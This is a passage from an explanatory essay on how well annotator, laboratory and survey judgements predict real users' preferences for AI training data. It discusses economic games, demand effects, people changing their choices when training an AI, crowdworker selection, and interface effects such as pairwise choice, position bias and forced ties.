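By Game 4, the laboratory task was also nearly identical to the behaviour it was supposed to predict. In both settings, a person who had just received some cash met a woman with a bucket and decided how much to put in. The correlation of 0.65 may therefore be close to the highest one could expect, since people are not perfectly consistent from one occasion to the next.

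None of the games predicted interest in volunteering, and the two most realistic ones had correlations near zero. The two field situations did not predict each other either, with a correlation of 0.02 between donating in the square and showing interest in volunteering among 366 participants. Generosity with coins and generosity with time seem to be different things, at least when a researcher measures each once. By the same reasoning, a person's choices in one AI product might poorly predict their choices in another, even if both records come from real use.

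Games predict behaviour outside the laboratory poorly partly because studies often measure each only once. In a separate study, *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error* (2023), Wang and Navarro-Martinez tracked people's helpful acts for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. The games predicted single acts poorly, but the correlation rose substantially as the researchers combined more acts and more rounds of the games. So a low correlation between one game and one donation doesn't prove that people lack stable dispositions, since one choice may be a poor measure of them.

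### How much field results differ from each other

Field results often differ a lot from one another, although the comparisons so far treat the field result as the standard for judging the laboratory result. The clearest evidence of this variation comes from nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented, such as making one option the default.

*Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how well nudges work across different settings. One meta-analysis of published studies had put the average effect at 0.43 standard deviations, but corrections for publication bias reduce it to 0.08 or less. The effects also vary widely. Assuming publication bias, 95 percent of them should fall between −0.92 and 1.08. If the effects are normally distributed, more than two fifths would be below zero, meaning that the nudge shifts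 behaviour in the opposite direction to the one intended.

Defaults are among the most reliable nudges, but their effects still vary. When researchers ran one default experiment on 11 pools of participants, the effect was significant in ten of them, but its size ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9. The direction of the effect was much more consistent than its size, though it sometimes reverses. In a study of colonoscopies, fewer people turned up when they received an appointment by post than when they had to book one themselves.

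Szaszi and colleagues name five sources of this variation: the people, the exact form of the nudge, the outcome measured, the setting and the analysis. Only some of these relate to whether a study takes place in a laboratory. Camerer had made a similar point about estimates of loss aversion (how much more people weigh losses than equal gains) and of the preference for immediate rewards. According to Kessler and Vesterlund, he showed that two estimates from the laboratory, or two from the field, differ about as much as one from each.

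Part of an apparent gap between laboratory and field results may be the ordinary variation between any two studies. A developer who compares one round of annotation with one batch of user data can't tell how much of the gap comes from the setting and how much from this variation. Adding a second round of annotation with different instructions, and a second batch of data from a different group of users, would at least show how much results vary within each setting.

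Published studies also tend to overstate effects. In published nudge studies, the median change in behaviour was 21 percent. In 126 trials that included everything the two largest American nudge units had run, the average was 8 percent, later corrected to 6.4 percent. If a published laboratory effect shrinks in the field, the cause may be an inflated published figure rather than the laboratory setting.

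### What each use of training data needs

Sometimes a developer asks annotators or simulated users only to find out which of two versions of a product people will prefer. For this purpose, they need to favour the same version as real users, even if not by the same margin. The evidence that they do is fairly encouraging when the difference between the versions is large, and much less so when it is small.

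To pick the better of two answers, a reward model must capture how strongly users like each quality, as well as which qualities they like. Suppose annotators and users both like accuracy and length. Greater accuracy adds 1 point to an answer's score in both settings, but extra length adds 1.5 points for annotators and only 0.5 for users. A long, less accurate answer would then score 0.5 points higher than a short, accurate one with annotators, and 0.5 points lower with users. By the Bradley-Terry formula, 62 percent of annotators would choose the long answer, but only 38 percent of users would. A reward model trained on the annotators' choices would therefore pick the wrong answer for users, even though both groups like the same qualities. Most answers differ in several ways at once, so the sizes of preferences matter in almost every comparison. The research gives much less assurance that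 these sizes will carry over from the laboratory than that the direction of each preference will.

Demonstrations also need to match real behaviour in amount. A system that learns to brake from people in a driving simulator copies how hard they brake, so they need to brake as hard in the simulator as they would on a real road. It isn't enough that they brake harder on a wet road in both settings. Researchers who validate simulators also distinguish between matching the amount of a behaviour and matching only the direction in which it changes.

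How people rank relative to one another matters when a system tries to learn what a particular person wants, for example to adapt to one user or predict how an individual judge would decide. The average correlation of 0.14 is a serious concern for such systems. Experiments by Wang and Navarro-Martinez suggest that developers should record many choices by the same person, in a task very close to the one the system will perform.

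An ordinary reward model pools everyone's judgements into one score, so it doesn't depend on how annotators rank relative to one another. Even if the annotators who care most about brevity at work are not those who care most about it at home, the pooled score can still be right if the overall balance of preferences is the same in both settings. The low correlations from economic games are therefore not, on their own, evidence against pooled preference data.

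## Who takes part and what they know about the recording

Annotators' overall preferences can differ from users' because knowing that they are training an AI changes what annotators choose, or because the people who sign up to annotate want different things than users do. Researchers have tested the first explanation directly, but in a bargaining game rather than an annotation tool.

### Playing a game to teach an AI

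In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people tend to reject offers below about 30 percent of the total.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, analysed the choices of 213 people on Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Each person responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and said nothing about training to the other 103. The training group also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, with a reminder that the AI would learn from what they did.

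The people training the AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than the other group did. The paper's test statistics imply a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. The two groups treated offers of $4 or more alike, and whether an offer supposedly came from a person or an AI made no detectable difference.

The participants may have acted out of self-interest, because they expected to play against the AI later for a bonus three times as large, and a fairer AI would have earned them more money. A second experiment, with 339 recruits, therefore added a group who were told that the AI would play against other people, not them. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the participants who expected to play the AI themselves. Both groups differed from the control group by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, and both also rejected more of the fair offers, mainly those of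 $4. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes a further version in which participants were told that nobody in the study would play against the AI. The results were similar.

Participants gave up very little money by rejecting an offer. Only one round, drawn at random, counted towards the bonus, and it paid 5 percent of the amount on the screen. Rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was drawn, or about 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues accept that people might care less about the AI's fairness if more money were at stake. This limitation is serious for economics but less so for annotation, because an annotator usually gives up nothing by choosing the answer she would like the AI to learn.

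Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report the same shift across five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to the university's own account, WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). The shift also persisted, which was a new finding. When the researchers invited people to play again and told them that no AI would learn from their choices this time, those who had trained an AI before kept behaving as if they were still training one. Treiman and colleagues call this a habit, but it might also be a wish to stay consistent with earlier choices, which would look the same in the data. Either way, people who have spent months training AI systems may be a poor source of evidence about how anyone behaves when not training one.

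It is less clear why people do this. The researchers had not asked participants about their motives, and Kool told WashU that participants might not have been thinking about the future. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) tried to find out by changing what the AI would learn. In these three experiments, the AI would learn to respond to proposals that participants or other people would make in a follow-up session. Participants who expected to make the proposals themselves had a reason to want the AI to accept low offers, since they could then keep more of the money. Accepting unfair offers during training would therefore have paid them more in both sessions, but participants rejected such offers. The researchers take this as a sign that people rely on intuition when they train an AI. The result is evidence against a selfish plan, but it is weaker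 evidence that people didn't deliberate, because someone could decide after careful thought that an AI shouldn't accept unfair offers.

Showing a picture of a webcam in every round may also make people feel watched. That would raise the weight on image in List's model even if they had no wish to teach the AI anything. The 2023 experiments always paired the picture with a mention of the training, so their results cannot separate the effects of the two.

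Whether the shift counts as an error depends on what the data is for. A model meant to predict how people bargain would overestimate how often they reject unfair offers. But if the developer wants to know how people think an AI should bargain, the choices people make when teaching it may be better evidence. People don't always teach an AI to be fair, though. Treiman and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it to post racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

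### Guessing what the researcher wants

People in a study may also adjust their behaviour to suit the researcher. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that convey the researcher's hypothesis to a participant. They include campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. Orne wrote that if a researcher gives the same test before and after a treatment, even the dullest student knows that the researcher expects a change.

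Orne wanted a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. He gave participants about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions on each, took away their watches and said he would return eventually. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up before the participants did. Orne then told participants to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they still went on for hours. They assumed it was an endurance test. These were informal trials with three or four people in each group, so they show that people can be this compliant, but not how common it is.

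Orne believed that most participants want the study to succeed, and many asked afterwards whether they had ruined it. He also suspected that cues about what the researcher expects work best when they are not too obvious, because participants who become fully aware of the expectation may overcompensate in trying to be honest. Asking participants afterwards what they had guessed is unreliable, since they know that a correct guess could disqualify their data, and the researcher would rather not hear it. Orne called this a "pact of ignorance".

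In annotation, unlike in an experiment, the developer openly states what it wants, and the annotator's job is to follow those instructions. Demand characteristics arise when annotators infer preferences beyond what the instructions state. Suppose a guideline never mentions length, but the longer answer is preferred in all six of its worked examples. Annotators may conclude that the developer likes long answers and choose accordingly.

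The size of such effects is hard to measure because the researcher can't observe what each participant has guessed. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, get around this by adding a cue of their own. They tell one group that they expect people who see these instructions to do more of something than they normally would, and tell another group that they expect less. If the deliberate cue is stronger than any hidden one, the behaviour they want to measure must lie between the two results:

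average when told "less" ≤ average without any demand effect ≤ average when told "more"

Suppose annotators choose the longer answer 70 percent of the time and unobserved users choose it 45 percent of the time. The developer tells some annotators that it expects them to choose longer answers more often than they normally would, and they do so 72 percent of the time. It tells others that it expects them to choose longer answers less often, and they do so 66 percent of the time. Without any demand effect, the share would lie between 66 and 72 percent, so a wish to please the developer could explain at most 4 points of the 25-point gap between annotators and users.

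De Quidt and colleagues applied the method to 11 standard tasks, including the ultimatum game, with about 19,000 online participants. The gap between the two groups averaged only 0.13 standard deviations, and in most tasks the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. A blunter cue, which told people they would do the researchers a favour by doing more or less of something, produced an average gap of 0.6 standard deviations and a gap of more than 1 in some tasks. For one task, which tested how hard people worked, the researchers also estimated that pleasing them was worth as much to participants as a 20 percent rise in pay.

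The method would fail if people did the opposite of what the researcher said, as Orne feared they might. De Quidt and colleagues found strong evidence that participants went along with the cue. The other assumption, that hidden cues are weaker than the deliberate one, is less likely to hold in annotation, because an annotator may depend on the same client for future work, while a participant in a single online study has little reason to please the researcher. A developer would do better to use the more explicit cue and accept a wider range of estimates.

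The effect of training an AI looks large compared with these figures. Just hearing about the training changed people's responses to unfair offers by 0.36 standard deviations in one experiment and by more than 0.6 in the other, although nobody told them how to respond. The comparison is rough because the studies used different samples and measured behaviour differently, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. De Quidt and colleagues distinguish the wish to please a researcher from a stake in the result, as when people understate their income in a survey to qualify for a benefit programme. Someone training an AI has a stake of that kind if she cares how the AI will treat people. The bounds on demand effects don't cover such a stake, so a developer who has shown that annotators aren't trying to please anyone still can't assume that they choose as they would for themselves.

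### Users who know they are training the system

In List's model, the reference value comes from people who don't know they are being studied. That is the wrong comparison for many AI products, because their users know that the system learns from what they do.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, studied this with music. Their model compares two kinds of listener. A naive listener responds to each song in whatever way is most enjoyable at that moment. A strategic listener considers the songs that will follow and tries to maximise

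U₁ + U₂ + … + U_T

where U₁ is the enjoyment from the first song, U_T the enjoyment from the last, and the app chooses later songs according to the listener's earlier behaviour. Say that playing a guilty pleasure to the end is worth 3 units more than skipping it. If the listener believes that the app will then play four more songs like it, each worth 1 unit less than what she would otherwise have heard, playing it costs her 1 unit overall. She skips a song she likes, and the app records that she dislikes it.

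Cen and colleagues built their own music player and recruited 750 people to use it. They promised half the participants personal recommendations at the end of the study and told the other half only that the researchers wanted to learn about people's tastes in music. Each participant then read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned. People told that it relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it relied mainly on listening time. The promise of recommendations also changed almost everything the researchers measured, which is one reason they give for thinking that participants weren't simply trying to please them.

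Nearly half of the participants said afterwards that they changed their behavior on the platforms they normally use to influence what they were shown. Some ignored content they liked so that the platform would not show them too much of it. Others browsed in private mode or kept separate accounts for different moods.

Hiding the recording from annotators may make their data less like deployment data, because users will know they are being recorded. What people believe about the training also matters. For example, someone using a music service is shaping her own future playlists, so she has a reason to hide a guilty pleasure. A paid annotator lacks that reason, but she is shaping a system for strangers and may choose what she thinks would be good for them. Truthfully telling annotators that their choices will train an AI doesn't remove this difference.

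### Crowdworkers, experts and volunteers

Even annotators who never thought about the recording could differ from users in what they know and why they take part. Annotators paid a fixed amount per comparison earn more per hour by working fast. Volunteers usually take part because the subject interests them, and they may enjoy detail that an ordinary user would skip.

Experts are a special case because developers hire them for knowledge that most users lack. For example, a parent might ask how much paracetamol to give a small child, and one answer might be easy to follow but get the dose wrong. The parent, who can't check the dose, would choose that answer, while a pharmacist working as an annotator would reject it. The pharmacist's choice predicts the parent's choice badly but is a much better guide to which answer the parent should get. However, the pharmacist may also mark down a correct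 answer for leaving out an exception that doesn't apply to this child, or prefer wording that the parent can't follow. It would make sense to ask pharmacists whether the dose is right, and parents which of the correct answers they understood.

Studies that show the same material to different groups test more directly whether the choice of annotators matters. In *Can we trust online crowdworkers?*, Jonell, Kucherenko and colleagues (2020) showed participants pairs of short videos of an animated character gesturing while speaking, and asked in which video the movements looked more human. Two versions of an AI model had produced the gestures. Twenty-four participants took part in a laboratory in Stockholm with a researcher in the room, 24 on Prolific, and 24 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers matched the Prolific group to the laboratory group on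 age, gender, education and student status. The Mechanical Turk workers were on average 13 years older than the others, and none were students.

The groups didn't differ detectably in which model they preferred or in how reliably they judged. This is only somewhat reassuring, because with one score per person, a comparison of two groups of 24 will usually detect only differences of around 0.8 standard deviations or more, and the laboratory effects that psychologists study are often smaller. The question also drew on common experience, since everybody has watched people gesture. Participants needed no special knowledge and had no use for the answer. They all took part for a reward, so the study compares ways of recruiting rewarded judges and doesn't show how such judges differ from users.

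Jonell and colleagues also review earlier research that found similar results for other tasks of perception and ability. Anonymous, unpaid volunteers scored about as well on difficult cognitive tests as people in laboratories. Crowdworkers judged speech nearly as well as experts after the researchers had removed anyone who did no better than chance on items with a known answer. A developer can filter raters this way on the paracetamol dose, but not on which explanation is more pleasant to read, because that question has no known answer.

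Filters also change who ends up in a study. In one earlier study of animated gestures, 79 percent of the online participants dropped out or failed most of the attention checks, which are trick items that catch people who aren't watching. The remaining fifth were no doubt more careful, but careful people may also have different preferences. Jonell and colleagues admitted Mechanical Turk workers only if they had completed at least 10,000 tasks and clients had approved at least 98 percent of their work. Such a rule keeps out careless workers, but it probably also favours people who are good at working out what a client wants, who are the most likely to respond to demand characteristics.

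### When reweighting people works

Developers can reweight annotators to match the mix of users, just as they can reweight comparisons to match the mix of questions in deployment.

Suppose 80 percent of annotators are under 40, but only 40 percent of users are. In both populations, 60 percent of the younger people and 80 percent of the older ones prefer the longer answer. Overall, 64 percent of annotators and 72 percent of users prefer it. Giving each younger annotator a weight of 0.5 and each older one a weight of 3 raises the annotators' figure to 72 percent. The weighting works because annotators in each age group prefer the longer answer as often as users of the same age.

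That stops being true when people join for reasons connected with their answers. Suppose half of all users are patient readers, 80 percent of whom prefer the longer answer, and half are in a hurry, 40 percent of whom prefer it. Overall, 60 percent of users prefer the longer answer. Reading pairs of answers for money appeals more to patient people, so 3 percent of them sign up, compared with 1 percent of the others. Three quarters of the annotators are then patient, and 70 percent of all annotators prefer the longer answer. If these percentages are the same in every age group, reweighting by age leaves the figure at 70 percent.

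Survey statisticians write this error as

error = covariance(chance of joining, answer) / average chance of joining

The covariance measures how much people who are more likely to join also tend to give a particular answer. Here it is 0.002, and dividing it by the average chance of joining, 0.02, gives an error of 0.10, or 10 percentage points. The formula doesn't include the number of annotators, so inviting ten times as many people would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't reduce this error.

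Reweighting by patience would recover the 60 percent if the developer knew how many of its annotators and users were in a hurry. Age and education are the easiest traits to obtain, but reweighting by them can make the results worse, as it sometimes did in Jin and colleagues' analysis. If few people over 40 do online annotation, those who do may be unusual for their age, and giving them a weight of 3 triples their influence.

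A cheaper check is to offer a higher fee to a randomly chosen half of the invited users. If more of them accept and the share preferring the longer answer falls, say from 70 to 66 percent, then the people the lower fee did not attract have different preferences. If more accept but the share stays the same, that is some reassurance, but only about people who can be persuaded by money.

### Annotators who ask an AI

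Weighting assumes that the listed participant gave the answer. An annotator working at home can paste the two responses being compared into a chatbot and submit its choice, or have it write a demonstration, which takes much longer to write by hand. Some developers use AI judgements deliberately and know which ones they are. When annotators use a chatbot without saying so, the developer pays for human preferences but receives an unlabelled mix of human and AI judgements.

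If people choose the longer answer 60 percent of the time, the chatbot chooses it 90 percent of the time, and annotators use the chatbot for a third of the comparisons, the recorded figure is 70 percent. The patient readers produced the same figure, so the developer can't tell from the total which problem it has. Demographic weights wouldn't help, since the annotator whose age is recorded didn't make the chatbot's choices. Attention checks, which researchers designed to catch people who aren't reading, may make matters worse, because a chatbot will follow an instruction that a tired person overlooks.

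Telling people that somebody will look at their use of AI reduces it, at least when the use is open. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants answered a question and could then switch to an AI's recommendation. When the AI disagreed with them, people in the control group switched 79 percent of the time. Those who knew that a member of the research team would review their AI use switched 6.9 percentage points less often and got fewer answers right, although their pay depended only on getting the answers right.

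That experiment allowed people to use the AI, whereas an annotator who uses one may be breaking a contract and has more to lose from a review. She can also hide her use of it by working on a second device. Even with a reviewer and no way to hide their use of the AI, participants followed its advice over their own judgment about 72 percent of the time.

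## How the question and the interface shape a preference

An annotator who reads both answers carefully, without a chatbot's help, may still have no preference between them. She has to pick one anyway, and her choice looks the same in the data as a real preference.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same survey questions at different times and found that on several political issues the answers were only weakly correlated. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion on these issues. Researchers call an answer given without an underlying opinion a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply this research to preference data, write that people give non-attitudes to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that survey results can change dramatically when "don't know" is one of the options.

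Other people form their view while answering. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference. The classic example is preference reversal, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971. Suppose one bet offers a 90 percent chance of winning €10 and another a 10 percent chance of winning €90. Both are worth €9 on average. Many people would rather play the first bet but put a higher price on the second. A common explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while naming a price in euros draws attention to the prize.

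The choices imply that the safer bet has the higher reward score, and the prices imply the opposite, so no single score can fit both sets of answers. A developer who collects only choices would not notice the conflict.

### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types, each of which calls for different treatment.

| Response | What lies behind it | Proposed treatment |
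|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the annotator answers because the task requires it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A misread answer or a misunderstood task | Fix the tool or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not a settled one | Train on it |

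They propose four consistency tests to tell these apart. A developer can ask the same question again later, reword it, swap the order of the answers, or compare responses to different items that involve the same value. They treat instability over time as a sign of non-attitudes and sensitivity to wording as a sign of constructed preferences. None of the tests would detect that one annotator reads "helpful" as "informative" while another reads it as "emotionally supportive", since both can answer consistently.

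Ghafouri and colleagues tried the approach on two public datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. The researchers found 44 cases in which a person scored the same model's identical reply to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one case of constructed preference, a person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

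These proportions describe only cases the researchers selected for being inconsistent. The researchers also relied on their own judgement of whether anyone could have a stable preference about the content, so it's not surprising that they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. PRISM participants saw several replies at once, so someone who gave the greeting a 10 may have been comparing it with a better one. It's also unclear how common inconsistency is in PRISM, because the paper puts it at 20 percent of similar pairs in one count and 55 percent in another.

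The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings. On three pairs they considered equivalent, 71 percent of people's paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17 percent were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for the same kind of help. This is good evidence that wording matters to some people, although it relies on only three pairs and on one researcher's judgment that they are equivalent.

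### What filtering removes

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points. But "inconsistent" has a different meaning here. It no longer refers to people who contradict themselves on the same or equivalent prompts. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme:

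inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means someone's ratings within a theme vary about as much as their ratings of unrelated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Li and colleagues designed theirs to range from benign to severe, and people's ratings followed the intended severity fairly well, with a correlation of .59. Suppose two annotators rate five invented prompts about privacy, ranging from how schools store grades to where a particular child lives. The first rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the second rates them 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100. The variances are 800 and 50. If random sets of either person's ratings have a variance of 800, the ratios are 1 and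 about 0.06. The first annotator counts as inconsistent, although she put the prompts in a sensible order and used most of the scale. A filter would remove her and keep the second annotator, who rated all five prompts as very harmful.

That may partly explain why they also found that people with low ratios rated prompts as more harmful (a correlation of −.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements bias the data towards permissiveness. It could also be that the ratio penalises people who distinguish mild cases from severe ones.

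The two headline figures also need careful interpretation. The 13.2 points are the difference in mean rating between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would move the overall mean by only 6.6 points. To get a verdict for each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority view. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The 18.6 percent seems to combine these 28 flips, but removing the inconsistent half would produce only the first 17, or about 11 percent. The researchers acknowledge that it is an open question whether removing that half would also produce a better reward model.

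### A weak preference or none

Inconsistent answers can reflect the strength of a preference rather than an error. If an annotator picks answer A over answer B in 75 percent of contexts, one can say that she has a weak but real preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry formula expresses as a score difference of 1.1. On this view, a developer only needs enough comparisons to measure how strong the preference is.

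*LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected people's preferences about where to place advertising in chatbot answers, gives this reading some support. When the researchers repeatedly split the data into random halves, the two halves gave almost the same overall preferences, with a reliability of about .97, so overall preferences can be stable even if individual answers are noisy.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading for many constructed preferences, but reply that the 75 percent could also come from someone with no preference, or from someone responding to a feature that the model shouldn't learn. For example, an annotator who always picks the answer on the left will choose A 75 percent of the time if A is on the left that often. They add that random noise wouldn't produce the bias towards permissiveness, but that argument depends on their inconsistency ratio.

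The first part of the reply seems right, even when reliability is high. Both halves of a dataset come from the same interface, so they share any distortion the interface causes. To find such a distortion, a researcher has to change the interface and see whether the answers change.

### Ratings against choices

According to Lambert, the largest decision in collecting preference data is whether annotators should score each answer or choose between answers. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared the two methods. Annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7, and in a separate task they saw two answers together and chose one or called them equal. The researchers then checked whether people also chose the higher-rated answer. The table gives the percentage of 500 comparisons in each combination of rating result and choice.

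| | Called equal side by side | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rating | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| A rated higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| B rated higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The two methods disagreed in about 59 percent of comparisons. In most of these, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. But in 14.2 percent of all comparisons, the winner changed, which is a third of the cases where both formats produced a winner. Some of this must be ordinary disagreement between people, since even within the pairwise format, annotators agreed with the majority of three others only 63 percent of the time, counting a tie against a winner as half an agreement.

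The format used for testing also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on pairwise choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. Both sets of training judgements came from an AI model because they had too few human ones. When people compared the selected answers with a reference system's, the choice-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the ratings-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people rated answers one at a time, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points respectively. A developer who trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate the improvement.

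Annotators agree more when they compare pairs than when they rate items singly. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, individual annotators' rankings correlated with the group's at .78 to .92 for pairwise comparisons and .71 to .87 for single ratings. The share of ratings that each annotator placed at either extreme of the scale ranged from 10 to 81 percent. But agreement between annotators doesn't show that they agree with users. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that AI judges were more easily swayed by assertive, wordy or flattering answers when comparing pairs than when scoring one answer at a time. If people are swayed in the same way, pairwise choice could lead annotators to agree on the wrong answer.

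### What else is on the screen

A pairwise tool also shows the annotator a second answer, which most users never see. In the comparison by Bansal and colleagues, annotators saw one answer at a time when they gave ratings and two when they made choices. Because the display and the kind of judgement changed together, the results can't show how much of the disagreement came from seeing a second answer. A researcher could test this by keeping the 1-to-7 scale and showing some annotators one answer at a time and others two together.

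Seeing a second answer can change how an annotator judges the first. Suppose answer A mentions that a train ticket is refundable only before departure, and answer B leaves this out. An annotator who sees both will mark B down, but a user who sees only B may be happy with it until she misses the train and can't get a refund. The comparison helps the annotator judge the quality of B, but makes the annotator's rating a worse predictor of the user's reaction. In other cases, the second answer only draws attention to a trivial difference, such as slightly neater formatting.

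Showing people more answers at once would make the task even less like ordinary use. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) tested six feedback interfaces with 360 people, who judged text summaries and colour adjustments to images. It recommends having people judge a whole list together, because a list conveys more information than single ratings or choices. That is a good reason to use lists for ranking outputs, but a user who receives one summary has no list to compare it with.

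Researchers who collect written language have a similar problem. For SQuAD, a 2016 question-answering dataset, crowd workers read a Wikipedia paragraph and then wrote questions about it. They already knew the answers and had the paragraph's wording in mind, unlike people who ask because they want to know. In 2019, Kenton Lee and colleagues at Google showed that simple keyword search was good enough for finding the right passage on datasets whose question writers already knew the answer. On questions from people who were looking for an answer, a trained search method beat keyword search by up to 19 percentage points. A developer who tested only on the first kind of dataset could have concluded that the trained method wasn't worth building.

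### Order

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had people compare four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned its position, and people explained their choice by citing differences that didn't exist. The effect is probably smaller when the options really differ.

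The usual remedy for position bias is to randomise which answer appears on which side. This stops position from favouring either answer on average, but it doesn't remove the effect entirely. Suppose A should score 1 point higher than B, so that 73 percent of people should choose it, and being on the right adds another point. People would then choose A 88 percent of the time when it is on the right and 50 percent when it is on the left. The average is 69 percent, and a reward model fitted to it would still score A higher, but by only 0.8 points.

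The order in which texts are presented can also affect AI judges. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) tested an AI evaluator by swapping the order of 30 pairs of texts. The evaluator's verdict on instruction following stayed the same for 77 percent of the pairs, and its verdict on quality stayed the same for 83 percent.

Wu tested how well annotators know their own choices. Fifty people on Prolific compared chatbot answers and then explained their decisions. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91 percent of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant chose an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star and, after the swap, praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

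Wu takes this as evidence that annotators construct their preferences. It shows that their explanations are a poor check on their choices, but it is weaker evidence about the choices themselves, because someone can choose for good reasons and forget half an hour or even half a minute later which of two unfamiliar texts she picked. The explanation page also showed only one answer, so participants couldn't compare it with the other.

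### Forced choice

In the study by Bansal and colleagues, annotators chose "equal" for 31 percent of pairs when the tool offered it. Without that option, they would have had to pick a winner each time. The effect of that forced choice on the data depends on how people pick when they have no preference.

Suppose that of 100 annotators, 56 prefer the longer answer, 14 prefer the shorter one, and 30 have no preference. If the developer allows ties and drops them before training, as Bansal and colleagues did, 80 percent of the remaining choices favour the longer answer. If the 30 must choose and do so at random, the figure is about 71 percent. If they all choose the longer answer because they take length as a sign of effort, it is 86 percent. Making people with no preference choose can therefore make the preference for length look weaker or stronger than it is.

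A little evidence from AI judges suggests that forced choices are less informative. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), the judges had to choose between answers even when they had given them the same total score. One judge, GPT-6-Sol, had such ties on only 17 questions. Its picks on these agreed with human evaluators 59 to 65 percent of the time, less often than its picks based on different scores.

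Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" option and advise developers not to penalise people for using it. That would help with non-attitudes, but annotators differ in how readily they declare a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the share of ties ranged from zero for one annotator to 26 percent for another. Dropping ties gives more influence to annotators who never declare one.

### Time limits

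Much less is known about how time limits affect preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that hurried annotators fall back on superficial features, and suggest reviewing unusually fast answers, but they didn't measure the effect. In 2023, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues wrote in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that they knew of no study that had measured fatigue, a related problem, in this kind of work.

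The closest result comes from *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), in which experts had the same amount of time with each of two tools. They made errors in 12.8 percent of preferences when comparing pairs and in 10.8 percent when they could explore and compare whole groups. So the display can affect error rates even when time is equal, but the study didn't vary the time.

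Giving annotators more time doesn't always make their judgments more realistic, either. Someone looking up a train platform glances at the answer for two seconds, and an annotator who studies it for two minutes may reward detail that the traveller never reads. Researchers could easily give annotators the same comparisons with and without a time limit and see whether the preference for longer answers changes.

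### Written guidelines

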